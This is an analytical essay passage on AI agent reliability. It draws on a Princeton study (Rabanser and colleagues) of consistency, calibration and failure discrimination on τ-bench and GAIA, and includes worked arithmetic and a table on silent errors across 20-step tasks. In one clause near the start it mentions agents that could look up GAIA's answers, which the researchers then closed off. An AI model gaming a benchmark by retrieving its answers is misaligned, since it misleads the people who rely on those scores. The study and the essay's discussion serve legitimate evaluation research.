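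Rabanser and colleagues have good reasons to score consistency this way. They want to separate it from accuracy, and an operator can work around a task that always fails. A mistake in an earlier version of their formula gave zero to every task without a unanimous result. They corrected it, closed several ways agents could look up GAIA's answers, and found the same overall trend.

The confidence results bear most directly on the incentive view. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination, measured by AUROC, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. The most accurate agent in the table had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance and slightly below the least accurate agent's. On τ-bench, withholding the least confident results would have helped most of the models no more than withholding results at random.

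If an agent reports the same confidence on every task, that confidence can't show which tasks it will fail. Penalties for wrong answers won't close the gap between reliability and capability if they only make the agent more cautious in general.

This doesn't refute the incentive view, because neither test rewarded the agents for accurate warnings. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers have deliberately trained for calibration but not yet for discrimination, though they can't confirm this because companies keep their training methods private. In experiments on small models, rewarding honest confidence improved discrimination. A fairer test would train an agent on long tasks with such a reward and measure whether its AUROC rose.

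Rare facts don't seem to be the main problem in these tasks either. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench, even though the agent could look up the fare and the policy. Many models also did worse when someone reworded the instructions, but they handled broken tools well. The researchers turned off random word choice wherever a model allowed it, so part of the variation between runs came from tiny numerical differences in how servers did the same calculations, which no argument about hallucination predicts.

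### Silent errors and unfinished work

Flagging failures reduces unflagged errors, but it doesn't complete more tasks. Suppose an agent must get all 20 steps of a task right and has an independent 97% chance of success at each one. It completes the task in 0.97²⁰, or 54%, of runs. If it flags four out of five of its failures, its chance of an unflagged error at each step falls from 3% to 0.6%. The share of runs with no unflagged errors is then 0.994²⁰, or about 89%, while the share in which the agent completes the task is still 54%.

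| Outcome of a 20-step run | Flags no failures | Flags 80% of failures | Flags every failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step right | 54.4% | 54.4% | 54.4% |
| Something failed, and the agent flagged every failure | 0% | 34.3% | 45.6% |
| At least one silent error | 45.6% | 11.3% | 0% |

With four in five failures flagged, about 89% of runs contain no silent error, but only 54% finish. Even an agent that never hallucinated would leave almost half of the runs incomplete. Replacing a silent error with a reported failure is a very large gain when the task is a payment or a prescription, but it still leaves the work unfinished for a company that wanted it done overnight.

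Flags do make the work easier to finish. The agent in the example raises about one flag for every two runs. If a person resolved each flagged problem, 89% of runs would end correctly, and that person would have to check only about one step in 40. If the agent instead tried again after each flag, with the same 97% chance of success, about 87% of runs would end correctly.

Both calculations are optimistic. A second attempt often fails for the same reason as the first, especially when errors cluster as they did in Humanity's First Exam. The example also leaves out the false alarms raised by an agent that can't reliably tell its correct steps from its wrong ones. If the agent wrongly flagged 10% of its correct steps, it would raise about two false alarms per run, and four out of five flags would be false. People soon learn to ignore warnings that are usually wrong.

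The 54% could be too low or too high. Agents sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, and clustered errors would spoil fewer runs than scattered ones, but an early error can make later ones more likely. Rojas warns that a model with a single-try accuracy of 96% to 98% can still fail most multi-step tasks. If steps are independent, a model with 96% accuracy per step fails more than half the time once a task has 17 steps, and one with 98% accuracy does so at 35 steps. To finish 20 steps in 95% of runs, an agent would need about 99.7% accuracy per step, which means cutting a 3% error rate to about a twelfth of its size.

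### What this means for the pace of AI progress

The essay *AI's Reliability Gap* argues that AI's unreliability will remain "a drag on its transformative potential well into the future". It relies on the Princeton study to show that AI is unreliable now, but the forecast needs separate support. The inevitability proofs don't provide it, because they set no minimum failure rate for useful systems and because most of the failures in this section weren't invented facts.

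The Princeton trend is better support, but it covers only two sets of tasks, and each agent used a single scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. According to a review posted on PREreview, practitioners improve reliability mainly by changing the scaffold, through retries, fallbacks and human checkpoints. The study held these fixed to compare models, but a company deploying an agent would adjust them.

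A model that always succeeds is automatically consistent, so one might expect reliability to come without separate work. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this holds only at perfect accuracy, and that researchers will keep designing harder tests as models improve. They are right about the hardest tasks at any given time, but a business that wants invoices processed needs only that task to be reliable. Each new generation of models could make it so while still being erratic at more ambitious tasks.

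How much unreliability slows progress depends largely on how hard it is to check a model's answers. Suppose a model finds a valid proof on one attempt in a hundred. If its attempts are independent, 300 of them will include at least one valid proof about 95% of the time, and a proof-checking program can discard the rest. Progress then depends almost entirely on peak capability. This helps explain how AI contributed to formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids, in the same year that models miscounted mugs. Software with thorough tests is similar, though weaker tests let more errors through. *Inference Scaling fLaws*, a paper listed on the site of Princeton University's *SAgE* group, analyses the limits of repeated sampling when the checker makes mistakes.

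Moderate reliability may be enough when a person reviews the output, and Rabanser and colleagues offer this as the reason coding assistants spread so widely despite their errors. But review takes time, so unreliability still reduces the benefit. It should reduce the benefit most in unattended work where mistakes are costly and hard to detect. Rabanser and colleagues say that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. If the agent flagged nearly all of its failures, a company might be able to let it do the 90% unattended and pay people to do the rest.
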